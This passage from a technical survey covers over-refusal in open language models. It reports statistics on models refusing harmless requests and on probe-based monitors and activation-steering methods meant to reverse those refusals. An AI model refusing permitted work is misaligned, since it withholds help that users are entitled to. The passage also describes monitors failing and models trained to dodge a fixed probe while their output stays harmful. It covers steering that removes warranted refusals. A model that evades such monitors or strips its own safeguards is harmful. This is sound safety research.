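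Chen and colleagues conclude that a model wrongly refuses harmless requests because it encodes them as harmful. If so, a probe in the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B would give many of these requests a high harm score, and a monitor using that probe would leave the refusals in place.

Zhao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same family of models, but the two groups measured different things. Chen and colleagues averaged activations over all the tokens of a request, while Zhao and colleagues read one carefully chosen token. Chen and colleagues also scored alarming requests whether or not the models refused them. Comparing two models can show that harm scores and wrongful refusals are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

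Each account could also be right about some refusals. A model may refuse some harmless requests because it represents them as harmful, and refuse others even though it represents them as harmless. A monitor based on harm scores can find only the second kind of refusal, so its value depends on how common that kind is in a particular model.

Llama-2-7B is also an extreme case, complying with only 11% of the harmless prompts that Chen and colleagues gave it from the hardest part of OR-Bench. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5 almost never refused an allowed prompt when its classifiers were off. The few refusals that remain in such a model may have quite different causes from Llama-2-7B's.

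### Refusals that depend on the task

Maskey and colleagues studied unwarranted refusals in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in July 2024. They gave it ordinary tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas or judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone. They counted any refusal of a benign task as unwarranted, however harmful the text was. This standard is more permissive than many providers' policies, which might forbid translating instructions for a weapon.

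The activations grouped mainly by task. Maskey and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares how close each example is to its own group and to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean clearer separation. The score for separation between the five tasks reached 0.45 at layer 12. Within a task, the score for separation between refused and answered requests reached only 0.17, at a later layer. A wrongly refused translation therefore lay among the translations the model had answered, not among the refused harmful requests.

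This partly helps a monitor, because it means wrongly refused requests look different from harmful ones. But it also suggests that no single pattern marks a refusal as wrong. The shift from answered to wrongly refused requests differed in direction across tasks, and it took more dimensions to describe than harmful refusals did.

Averaged over tasks, this shift had a cosine of 0.41 with the general refusal direction at layer 17. That is well above chance, since two random directions in Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space rarely have a cosine above 0.05. But some of the overlap comes from the method, because Maskey and colleagues measured both directions from the same average of answered benign requests.

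With a cosine of 0.41, a monitor could still distinguish wrongly refused requests from harmful ones. Suppose the average shift for wrongly refused requests were half as long as the shift for harmful ones. Along the general direction, the average wrongly refused request would then be about 0.2 of the way from the answered benign requests to the refused harmful ones (0.5 × 0.41), so a threshold at the midpoint would put it on the benign side. But this direction mixes harm with refusal, as in the two-number example, so the cosine does not show which of them the wrongly refused requests share with the harmful ones. It also does not show whether Llama-3.1-8B has a separate harm signal like the one Zhao and colleagues describe.

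The two papers appear to disagree about the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests were closer to refused harmful ones at that point, while Maskey and colleagues, who also read the final token, found them among ordinary tasks. The most likely reason is that the papers used different kinds of requests. Maskey and colleagues used tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, which differ so much that the task dominates any measure of distance, while Zhao and colleagues used plain instructions without such strong groupings.

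The evidence that unwarranted refusals vary by task is thin. All 48 in the main dataset came from two tasks, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis. The model made no unwarranted refusals when asked to decode ciphers or answer questions from supplied documents. The paper's counts of harmful refusals are also inconsistent, since the figures for individual tasks sum to 104 but the stated total is 75. Maskey and colleagues found similar task clusters in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, but these provide little evidence about refusals.

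### Why a perfect probe can prove little

Maskey and colleagues also trained a probe to separate unwarranted refusals from warranted ones, the distinction a monitor must make. The probe was almost perfectly accurate from the first layer onward.

The probe's accuracy at the first layer is not convincing evidence that the model represents the two kinds of refusal differently. At that point the model has done little more than look up its input tokens, so the probe is probably responding to wording. The harmful requests and the benign tasks came from different datasets and used different vocabulary, and Maskey and colleagues warn that the probe may have picked up on this. If a classifier trained on the words alone did equally well, the probe's accuracy would be no evidence of a difference in how the model represents them.

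*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) uses political censorship to show another reason that high accuracy can be misleading. Frank trained linear probes on nine open models to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts, on topics such as Tiananmen Square, from 24 matched controls. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at every layer tested, but this may not mean that the models have a special representation of political sensitivity.

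Frank then trained what he calls null probes, which apply the same method to distinctions unrelated to censorship. Probes for food against technology, science against history, and geography against music also reached 100% accuracy. When Frank randomly shuffled the labels on the political prompts, probes on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B still fitted the shuffled labels perfectly from the third layer onward.

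The explanation is simple algebra. A linear probe for activations of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 weights to choose. Fitting 48 prompts means satisfying 48 equations of the form

w·hᵢ = yᵢ,

where hᵢ is the activation vector of prompt i and yᵢ is its label. With far more unknowns than equations, a solution exists for any set of labels, as long as none of the 48 vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore guaranteed in advance. Even 3,000 prompts, the number Karne used, would be fewer than 4,096 weights.

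Testing the probe on prompts it has not seen solves this problem. With shuffled labels, accuracy on unseen prompts fell to about 50%, or chance. When Frank used the true labels to train probes on five political topics and tested them on a sixth, average accuracy in eight models ranged from 94% to 100% at each model's best layer. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results, and some topics had only two test prompts. In one model, GLM-4-9B, accuracy averaged 79% over the middle and later layers, against 95% at the best one. But the difference between true and shuffled labels is large enough to show that the probes had learned something general.

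Maskey and colleagues had 48 unwarranted refusals and, by their stated total, 75 warranted ones. A probe could memorise so few examples, so its accuracy on the training data would be meaningless. Testing on a random sample of unseen requests would rule out memorisation, but the probe could still rely on wording, because those requests would come from the same datasets. Frank's method of leaving out a whole topic suggests a harder test, training the probe on refused translation requests and checking whether it recognises wrongful refusals in sentiment analysis. The probe may well fail this test if unwarranted refusals vary by task.

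### Which claims hold, and for which models

The claim that probes can detect harm from a model's activations has the most support. Deployed probes already screen traffic, which would not work as it does if the signal were an artefact of small datasets. It is still unclear how well the signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording. This matters more for reversing refusals than for screening ordinary traffic.

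The separation of harm from refusal is well supported in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, mainly because steering along the harmfulness direction had effects that a refusal signal can't explain. It may not hold in other models. Frank compared each model's direction for political sensitivity with its direction for harmful requests. The two were almost unrelated in models from three developers, with cosines of about 0.05, but in a fourth developer's model the cosine reached 0.93 in the early layers. Directions from one model also didn't work in another. These results concern politics, but they are a good reason to measure harm and refusal in each model individually.

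Whether the harm signal is more accurate on wrongly refused requests depends on the model and on where the probe reads it. Zhao and colleagues' results support the claim at the last token of a request, and the Llama-3.1-8B results are at least compatible with it for two tasks. In the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B, the claim looks false for many requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* also suggests that the benefit is limited to harmless requests that sound alarming.

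All of this evidence comes from open models, most of them small and at least two years old. Leading commercial models usually reason at length before they reply, so a decision to refuse may form long after the tokens that Zhao and colleagues examined. A provider could test the idea on its own model by labelling a sample of refusals as warranted or unwarranted under its policy, then checking whether the unwarranted ones have lower harm scores.

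## A monitor that checks refusals as well as answers

A two-sided monitor looks for answers that the policy forbids and refusals of requests that the policy allows. There appears to be no published account of a deployed system that uses probes to reverse refusals, although a provider could run one without announcing it. The closest thing in production is a check in two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models that lets a reply resume after it was paused because of a suspicious internal pattern, but this corrects the monitor's false alarm rather than a refusal by the model. A two-sided monitor is still a proposal, though researchers have tested most of its parts.

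### Two scores and where to read them

The monitor needs a harm score, which estimates whether the policy disallows the request, and a refusal score, which estimates whether the model will refuse it. It acts only when one score is high and the other is low.

| | Low refusal score | High refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| High harm score | Suspected unsafe compliance | Refusal stands |
| Low harm score | Answer stands | Suspected unwarranted refusal |

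Once the model has replied, a developer can judge the reply itself and no longer needs the refusal score. The score is useful earlier because it lets the system act before the user sees a refusal.

The harm and refusal scores should come from different tokens, since harm and refusal are easiest to separate at the end of the request. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared harm scores for pairs of harmless prompts, one that the model refused and one that it answered. When they read the score just before the reply, the refused prompt scored higher in 89% of pairs in the median model. A score read there is a good measure of refusal but a poor measure of harm, because it tends to be higher for harmless prompts that the model refuses.

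At the last token of the request, the figure was 62%, much closer to the 50% expected by chance. But in 6 of the 15 models, mostly ones that refuse often, the harm score was still correlated with the model's own wrongful refusals after the researchers accounted for how often other models refused the same prompts. A monitor on those models would miss some wrongful refusals.

One of the harmless prompts asked for four synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused it. The score read before the reply marked the prompt as harmful, but the score read at the end of the request did not, so only the end-of-request score could have exposed the wrongful refusal. Llama-3-8B answered the same prompt, but its end-of-request score gave a false alarm.

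### Collecting and labelling the examples

The training data should include both refused and answered examples of harmful and harmless requests. A probe trained only on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones can't learn to tell harm from refusal. Latent Guard's original recipe uses 100 examples of each of these two correct outcomes.

Examples of the errors are hard to find. The recipe includes an optional step that adds harmful requests the model answered, but when Mishra and colleagues tried it on 15 models, 14 of them had still refused at least 95% of the harmful examples. A developer would have to search for errors and give them extra weight in training.

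Each example needs two labels, one for whether the policy allows the request and one for whether the model answered or refused. Whoever applies the policy should not see the model's reply. If the developer treated a refusal as evidence of harm, every request the model wrongly refused would be labeled harmful, and the probe would learn to classify those refusals as correct.

The training data also needs hard negatives, which here are harmless prompts that look alarming. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 100 malicious prompts and 100 benign ones, after removing any benign prompt likely to trigger a refusal. The probes then classified alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench much as they classified malicious ones. The researchers conclude that the models can't distinguish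 the two. But the probes may not have learned the difference because their training data included no alarming prompts labeled harmless. Either way, a monitor using these probes would rarely flag a wrongful refusal.

Training a probe on hard negatives from one source may not stop it from flagging harmless prompts from another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes trained on XSTest still flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts at their default threshold.

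Training on hard negatives can also make a classifier worse. Karne fine-tuned a guard model on harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, then tested it on indirectly worded harmful requests that the protected model would answer. The guard caught 42% of them, but only 4% after Karne added 1,350 harmless OR-Bench prompts to its training data. Those prompts are mostly worded indirectly, so the guard had apparently learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request is safe.

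Karne also produced the opposite error by training a guard on harmful requests written in blunt, direct and indirect versions. The guard caught 98% of the harmful test requests, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Rewriting the harmless training examples in the same three ways cut false alarms on those requests to 1.1%, while the share of harmful requests caught fell to 89%. Karne did not repeat this with probes, but a probe could also learn to associate a style of wording with harm. The remedy is to include each style in both the harmful and the harmless training examples.

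Topic can mislead a probe in the same way. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses 70 pairs of requests, each matching a harmful action with legitimate work on the same subject. Probes trained on general data from five models caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so a good result on XSTest is weak evidence that a probe can handle requests like these.

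Training on the matched pairs largely solved the problem. In the three models where Schwarz tried it, AUROC on held-out pairs was at least 0.98, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 for the general probes on the same models. Classifiers trained on the same pairs but given only the words of the requests reached about 0.95, so much of the improvement came from better examples and did not require access to activations.

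### One probe for the error itself

A developer could skip the two scores and train a single probe to detect mistakes. If it has to catch both kinds of mistake, a linear probe may be unable to do so. Suppose the activations held only two signals, harm and refusal, each equal to 0 or 1. The correct outcomes are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the mistakes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear probe would compute

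s = w₁ × harm + w₂ × refusal + b,

and s would have to be positive for mistakes and negative for correct outcomes. The two mistakes require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two correct outcomes require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. Both can't be true, so no choice of weights works.

A classifier with more than one layer can get around this. In *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to give high scores to wrongful refusals and harmful answers, and low scores to correct refusals and harmless answers. When they used it to steer Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered 82.6% of a set of harmless OR-Bench prompts, up from 57.3%, and complied with no more harmful requests than before on one safety test.

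The difficulty also disappears if the developer trains only on refused requests. Refusal is then always 1, so the probe only has to separate allowed requests from disallowed ones. This amounts to a harm probe with the advantage of being trained on exactly the cases it will judge. But such examples are scarce, and the probe may learn differences in wording rather than whether a request is allowed, as the one Maskey and colleagues trained may have done.

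Label errors also do more damage to a probe trained on mistakes across all requests than to a harm score trained on policy labels alone. An error in either the policy label or the behaviour label puts one of the probe's examples in the wrong class, but errors about what the model did don't affect the harm score. Even a probe trained only on refusals needs very accurate labels if unwarranted refusals are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 refusals are unwarranted and a reviewer mislabels 5% of each kind. The reviewer will label 95 refusals as unwarranted correctly and 45 incorrectly, so about a third of the probe's positive examples will be wrong.

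Labels that record whether a model refused or answered can be very inaccurate. Jiang and colleagues labelled replies by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". Mishra and colleagues also used phrase matching, but found that one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, began helpful answers with "As an AI", which this method can mistake for refusals. They also audited 135 replies to harmful requests that phrase matching had counted as answers, and found that only 13 gave harmful help.

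A language model can judge replies more accurately. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared their AI judge with people on 600 examples and found 92.5% agreement, though the judge labelled somewhat too many replies as refusals. Judges also need rules for borderline replies. The rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count a vague reply with no substance as a refusal and a request for missing information as ambiguous.

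Two scores are the better starting point because each can be trained on far more data. A developer would still need a sample of real refusals, labelled according to policy, to test whether the harm score works on them.

### SafeSwitch

The closest published design is SafeSwitch, which uses two probes to decide when a model should refuse. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, trained one probe to estimate whether a request is harmful and another to estimate whether the model will comply. SafeSwitch multiplies the two estimates:

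p(unsafe output) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If the result exceeds 0.5, SafeSwitch replaces the model's final layer with a version trained to produce refusals that give reasons. Otherwise the model continues as normal. The final layer turns activations into probabilities for the next token, and its replacement has about 6% as many parameters as the whole model.

To train the probes, Han and colleagues took harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety test, and had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each with the same sentence structure. They added ordinary reading-comprehension questions, for a total of 11,000 prompts. The two-probe design beat a single probe for unsafe output by at least four points of F1, which combines the share of targets a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Letting the model generate three tokens first made compliance easier to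 predict but harm harder to detect, which is another reason to read the two signals at different points.

SafeSwitch was tested on four models. The SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM columns show harmful compliance, so lower is better. On XSTest, higher scores mean fewer unwarranted refusals.

| Model | SORRY-Bench, before → after | TrustLLM, before → after | XSTest, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 → 6.6 | 19.2 → 7.6 | 73.5 → 62.5 |
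| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 → 11.1 | 28.1 → 9.0 | 70.5 → 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8 → 9.0 | 36.8 → 9.5 | 74.0 → 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9 → 7.6 | 37.1 → 12.6 | 79.0 → 55.5 |

Harmful compliance fell by 85% to 91% on SORRY-Bench and by 61% to 74% on TrustLLM. The SORRY-Bench reduction is probably inflated because the probes were trained on requests from that test. When Han and colleagues trained Llama's refusal layer without SORRY-Bench, the harmful compliance rate on it was 29.6%, about half the original rate. Accuracy on trivia questions barely changed, but scores for following ordinary instructions fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points.

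The probes help limit unwarranted refusals. With the refusal layer always on, XSTest scores dropped to between 2 and 40.5. But SafeSwitch lowered all four models' XSTest scores by 9 to 23.5 points, because it can add refusals but not remove them. The questions it wrongly flagged included ones about killing a mosquito and discrimination under the Jim Crow laws.

The same two probes could in principle look for the opposite error:

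p(unwarranted refusal) = (1 − p(harmful request)) × (1 − p(compliance))

For a request with a 10% chance of being harmful and a 20% chance of compliance, SafeSwitch's formula gives 0.02 and this one gives 0.72. Han and colleagues did not test this second formula. It would probably miss many wrongful refusals, because the harm probe makes mistakes on the same kinds of requests that models wrongly refuse.

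Aziz and colleagues built a system for languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Burmese, that steers the model towards refusal when a classifier labels the request harmful and away from refusal when it doesn't. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. However, the system relies on a single harm score for each request and doesn't check whether the model was about to make a mistake.

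### What to do about a suspected mistake

When the monitor flags a refusal, the system can do something other than answer immediately. The table ranks four possible responses from least to most harmful if the refusal was correct.

| Response | If the refusal was right |
|---|---|
| Log it for retraining | The refusal stands, but a wrong label could affect later versions of the model |
| Send it to a person or a second classifier | A forbidden answer gets out only if the reviewer is also wrong |
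| Ask the user for context | A dishonest user gets a chance to invent a justification |
| Try again | The model may give the forbidden answer immediately |

Logging is safest if people check the labels before training on them. Training directly against a probe's score can backfire. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* found that models trained against a fixed probe learned to avoid its flags while their output stayed largely harmful. Regularly retraining the probe greatly reduced the problem. A model trained to avoid flags for unwarranted refusal might similarly change its activations but keep refusing.

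A second classifier helps less if it has the same weaknesses as the first. Karne tested 21 pairs of monitors, and in 15 of them, both monitors missed the same harmful requests more often than expected by chance. A person can check facts that no probe can determine from a request, such as whether a security tester has the system owner's permission.

Asking for context works well for honest users, especially if the refusal explains what is missing. But the model should not base its new decision on an unverified explanation. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, models refused 65% of harmful requests that had superficial wording changes, but only about 5% of those that included a justification. The tests counted refusals by matching phrases, which misses some refusals, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

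Retrying is the riskiest option because no other safeguard checks the model's answer before the user sees it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three ways of getting Llama models to answer wrongly refused prompts, including rephrasing them, and all three also increased answers to unsafe prompts. Simply repeating a prompt is risky too, since a model with a 5% chance of answering a harmful request on each independent attempt has a 34% chance of answering at least once in eight attempts. Sending the retry to a less capable model would limit the damage.

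### When to release an answer automatically

Suppose a system makes 5,000 refusals, 3,000 of them unwarranted, and a monitor finds 80% of the unwarranted refusals but wrongly releases 5% of the warranted ones. The monitor then restores 2,400 good answers and releases 100 bad ones, a ratio of 24 to 1.

If only 500 of the 5,000 refusals are unwarranted, the same monitor restores 400 good answers and releases 225 bad ones, less than 2 to 1. In general, if u is the share of refusals that are unwarranted,

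good releases / bad releases = 0.80u / (0.05(1 − u)) = 16 × u / (1 − u).

Bad releases outnumber good ones when u falls below 1 in 17, or about 6%. A provider therefore has to estimate u from a labelled sample of its own refusals, preferably separately for each subject.

The 5% in this example may be optimistic. In Karne's results, a linear probe with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary benign prompts missed 5% of the bluntly worded harmful requests that the model refused, 16% of the direct ones and 33% of the indirect ones. If the monitor wrongly released 33% of warranted refusals, the first case would produce 2,400 good answers and 660 bad ones, and the second would produce 400 good and 1,485 bad.

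A stricter rule would release only requests with very low harm scores. That would prevent some bad releases but leave more wrongful refusals in place, because harmless requests that sound alarming tend to score higher than ordinary ones. The threshold would also need to be adjusted for each language. Aziz and colleagues found that harm scores are lower in languages with little training data, so a threshold set in English could release too many harmful requests in Burmese.

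A second check can greatly improve the ratio of good to bad answers released in the less favourable case. If a reviewer approves 90% of the 400 good releases and stops 80% of the 225 bad ones, 360 good answers and 45 bad ones get through, a ratio of 8 to 1. If the reviewer shares the monitor's weaknesses and stops only 40% of the bad ones, the ratio is less than 3 to 1.

Automatic release is defensible for subjects where most refusals are unwarranted, a bad answer would do little damage, and the provider has measured how often answers to indirectly worded requests are wrongly released. Someone asking how to kill a mosquito should not have to wait for a reviewer. A second check is needed where unwarranted refusals are uncommon, where the policy depends on who is asking, or where one bad answer could do serious harm. With biological weapons, for example, even 24 good answers might not make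 up for one bad one. Providers would also have to keep measuring, since people with harmful requests may send more of them once they learn that some refusals get reversed.

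## Changing activations to undo an unwarranted refusal

When a monitor finds that a refusal was unwarranted, the system still has to produce an answer, and asking the same model again may only lead to another refusal. The developer can instead steer the model by changing its activations while it processes the request, so that it answers. The hard part is doing this without also making the model answer requests it should refuse.

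### Adding a direction and removing one

The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector:

h′ = h + αr

As before, h is the activation vector and r is the refusal direction. The number α sets the strength of the change, with positive values pushing the model towards refusing and negative values pushing it towards answering. The activations shift by the same amount for every request.

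The other kind, called projecting out or ablation, removes whatever part of the activation lies along r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. Subtracting that much of r from h removes the part of h along r and leaves the part at right angles to r unchanged.

Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The component of h along r is h·r = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding r with α = −1 gives (1.4, 0.2) and reduces the component to 1. Projecting r out gives (0.8, −0.6) and reduces it to 0. If a request's activation had a component of only 0.5 along r, adding r with the same α would overshoot to −0.5, while projecting r out would still give 0.

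### Removing the refusal direction from every request

Projecting out the refusal direction all the time, the obvious remedy for unwarranted refusals, can remove more of a warranted refusal than of an unwarranted one. In the earlier example with one number for harm and one for refusal, the refusal direction pointed diagonally. A correctly refused harmful request at (1, 1) lies entirely along that diagonal, so projecting out the diagonal moves it to (0, 0), the position of a harmless request that the model answers. A wrongly refused harmless request at (0, 1) lies only partly along the diagonal, so it moves to (−0.5, 0.5) and keeps half its refusal signal.

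Maskey and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Projecting out the general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. In a second comparison that included both kinds of refusal, unwarranted refusals fell from 55% to 25%, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%. These are single runs on one small model, but the drop was much larger for refusals of harmful requests, which the model should keep.

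A better choice of direction might help. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this with 11 directions, each computed from a different kind of request, such as those that ask for help with crimes, are too incomplete to answer, or sound alarming but are harmless. Most pairs of directions had cosines of only 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers steered three models towards refusal along each direction, using 200 prompts chosen so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones.

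None of the directions increased refusals of harmful prompts while leaving benign ones alone. Even the direction computed from alarming but harmless requests made Gemma-2-9B refuse 98% of the harmful prompts and 100% of the benign ones. The share of prompts handled correctly was 50% before steering and between 47.5% and 53.5% after it, across all 33 combinations of model and direction. At these strengths the models refused nearly everything, which would hide any difference in selectivity between directions, but the paper reports that the two refusal rates also rose together at weaker strengths. The directions did change the style of refusal, with some producing moral objections and others producing confusion or a reminder that the model isn't human.

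Those experiments mostly added refusals. When the researchers projected out a direction based on safety refusals, unwarranted refusals dropped towards zero, but safety refusals collapsed as well. A selective method therefore has to choose which requests to steer, or vary how it steers each one.

### Steering only when a condition holds

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a switch into the first formula:

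h′ = h + f·α·v

The vector v is a refusal direction, and f is either 1 or 0. To set f, the system measures how closely a request's activations line up with a second direction, computed from harmful and harmless examples, and compares the result with a threshold. A search over the training examples picks the layer, the threshold and whether f is 1 above or below it. On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, f is 1 when the value at layer 7 is below 0.048.

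Lee and colleagues built the method mainly to add refusals. On Hermes 2 Pro, it raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, though, without the alarming wording that causes most wrongful refusals. Reversing the sign of v removes refusals instead, but Lee and colleagues demonstrate this only briefly.

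Jiang and colleagues later tested conditional steering as a remedy for unwarranted refusals. The trade-off was much better than with global removal. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70.3% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard set, up from 57.3%, and its compliance with harmful requests on one safety test rose from 10% to 12%.

The weak point of conditional steering is the test that decides when to apply it. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that when conditional steering was set to add refusals, accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell to 0% in every model tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model wrongly refused them. Jiang and colleagues saw a drop of only about one point on a mathematics test with the same model, perhaps because they were using the method to reduce refusals, and steering a mathematics problem away from refusal by mistake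 does little damage. Doing the same to a harmful request, however, would remove a warranted refusal.

### Steering by task

A developer who runs a translation service knows that nearly every request is for a translation, whatever the text is about. *SafeConstellations* (Maskey, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of knowledge as the condition for changing activations. The method builds on the finding that activations group mainly by task.

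Before deployment, the developer runs the model on labelled examples of each task. At every layer, the system stores the average activation for examples the model answered acceptably and the average for those it refused. The difference between the two averages is the steering direction for that task and layer. The system later compares a new request's activations with the stored averages to identify the task. It steers only if it identifies the task with high confidence and the developer has listed that task as benign. It then picks about four layers where the request's activations most resemble those of refused examples, and steers more strongly where the resemblance is greater.

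The test used 270 prompts that asked for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis on safe or harmful text. Unwarranted refusals fell from 17.8% to 4.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.2% to 3.0% in Qwen1.5-7B, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change. In Llama, refusals fell from 46.7% to 8.9% for translation but only from 36.4% to 18.2% for sentiment analysis.

Evaluators need to check whether replies are useful as well as whether the model refuses, because the refusal rate can fall when the model stops making sense. In one of the paper's comparisons, strong steering at fixed layers, without the task-specific directions, also reduced Llama's unwarranted refusals, to 7.0%. But some of the replies that replaced refusals were garbled text or one word repeated over and over, and the evaluation still counted them as direct answers.

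The main results for SafeConstellations don't include refusals of harmful requests, but Maskey and colleagues report them for Llama-3.1-8B in their comparison with global removal. Steering by task cut unwarranted refusals from 55% to 0%, but it also cut refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 30%. The method is supposed to leave harmful requests alone, so it must have misclassified many of them as benign tasks, unless the comparison ran without that restriction. Either way, the steered model answered 70% of the harmful requests, twice as many as before. That makes the method hard to recommend outside narrow services where harmful requests are rare and the task is known in advance.

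### Following a score downhill

The activation-energy method has no switch. It relies on the small neural network already described, which gives both kinds of mistake high scores, or energies. Jiang and colleagues use the network to compute a different push for each activation vector:

h′ = h − η∇E(h)

E(h) is the network's score, and η sets the step size. The gradient ∇E(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the activations towards a lower score. The system repeats this step for every token the model generates, at the layers where the network performed best in validation.

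A toy example shows how one rule can correct opposite mistakes. Let a stand for harm and b for refusal, and let E = (a − b)². E is 0 at the correct outcomes, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at the mistakes, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The gradient is zero at both correct outcomes, so a gradient descent step leaves them unchanged. At the wrongful refusal (0, 1), the gradient is (−2, 2), and a step with η = 0.25 leads to (0.5, 0.5). This lowers the refusal signal, as intended, but raises the harm signal by the same amount, because making the request look more harmful also reduces the mismatch. A real network has far more ways to reduce the mismatch without raising the harm signal, but nothing in the training objective rules out raising it.

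The table shows the share of prompts each model answered before and after steering. The harmless prompts that sound alarming are OR-Bench's hard set, and the harmful ones come from JailbreakBench, a safety test.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8% → 78.4% | 3% → 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 82.6% | 10% → 10% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.5% → 97.2% | 49% → 43% |
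| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% → 80.6% | 12% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% → 84.8% | 14% → 10% |

No model answered more of the harmful prompts than before, the best result of any method here. On a second safety test, though, Llama-2-7B's harmful compliance rose slightly, from 1.6% to 2.5%. General knowledge scores did not change, and the average time per prompt on Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds.

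The large gains come from the older Llama models, which refused the most to begin with. The Qwen3 models gained between 2 and 6 points. A current commercial model that rarely refuses allowed requests would have even less to gain.

### Refusals triggered by emotional wording

Researchers can isolate the cause of some unwarranted refusals. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a sentence about the user's feelings before each benign request, without changing the request itself. The refusal rate rose from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. The models often offered sympathy without answering the question.

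Each request exists in a plain and an emotional version, so EmoRSS can measure how the emotional sentence changes the activations. It trains a probe to find the refusal direction. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation vector into many simpler features, and keeps the 32 features that line up best with that direction. The average change in those features from the plain to the emotional version gives a vector for the shift that emotion causes. EmoRSS subtracts a multiple of this vector from the activations at the last token before the reply.

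Subtracting the shift at its measured size reduced refusals only slightly, to 18.8% in Llama and 18.0% in Qwen. When Miao and colleagues subtracted 20 times the shift in Llama and 10 times the shift in Qwen, refusals fell to 7.3% in both. Harmful compliance stayed at 0% in Llama and rose from 0.5% to 2.1% in Qwen, whose MMLU score fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

Llama refused 17.2% of the same requests in plain wording, so a method that only cancelled the effect of emotion should bring the refusal rate back to about 17%, but it fell to 7%. At 20 times its natural size, the vector is probably suppressing refusals in general. It was still more selective than projecting out a single refusal direction, which on these emotional requests raised Llama's unwarranted refusals to 26.1% and its harmful compliance to 3.7%.

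Miao and colleagues also checked whether the replies were useful. Of 128 benign emotional requests, Llama gave a real answer to 98 without steering and 112 with it, and Qwen went from 110 to 119. The sample is small, but counting real answers gives better evidence than a refusal rate, because a reply that offers sympathy but no answer counts as a failure.

### Retraining instead of steering

A developer can also build the correction into the model's weights. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ACTOR, which retrains a single layer so that harmless requests produce activations with less of the refusal direction and harmful requests produce activations with more. The size of each change is proportional to h·r, so activations far along the refusal direction move further than those near the boundary. Averaged over five tests, Llama-2-7B's compliance with harmless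 requests rose from 61.5% to 90.7%, while its refusals of plainly harmful ones fell only from 99.6% to 99.0%. Gemma-7B's compliance rose by only about 5 points, and its safety fell by 1.5 points.

Dabas and colleagues argue that fixed steering vectors depend too much on the data used to compute them. For one steering method, computing the direction from a different set of prompts cut average compliance from 86.4% to 63.9%. Retraining avoids this problem and adds no computation when the model runs. But it changes the model for everyone, so a monitor can't apply it to only one suspicious refusal. It fits better with the option of logging mistakes and training on them later.

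### Steered models are easier to manipulate

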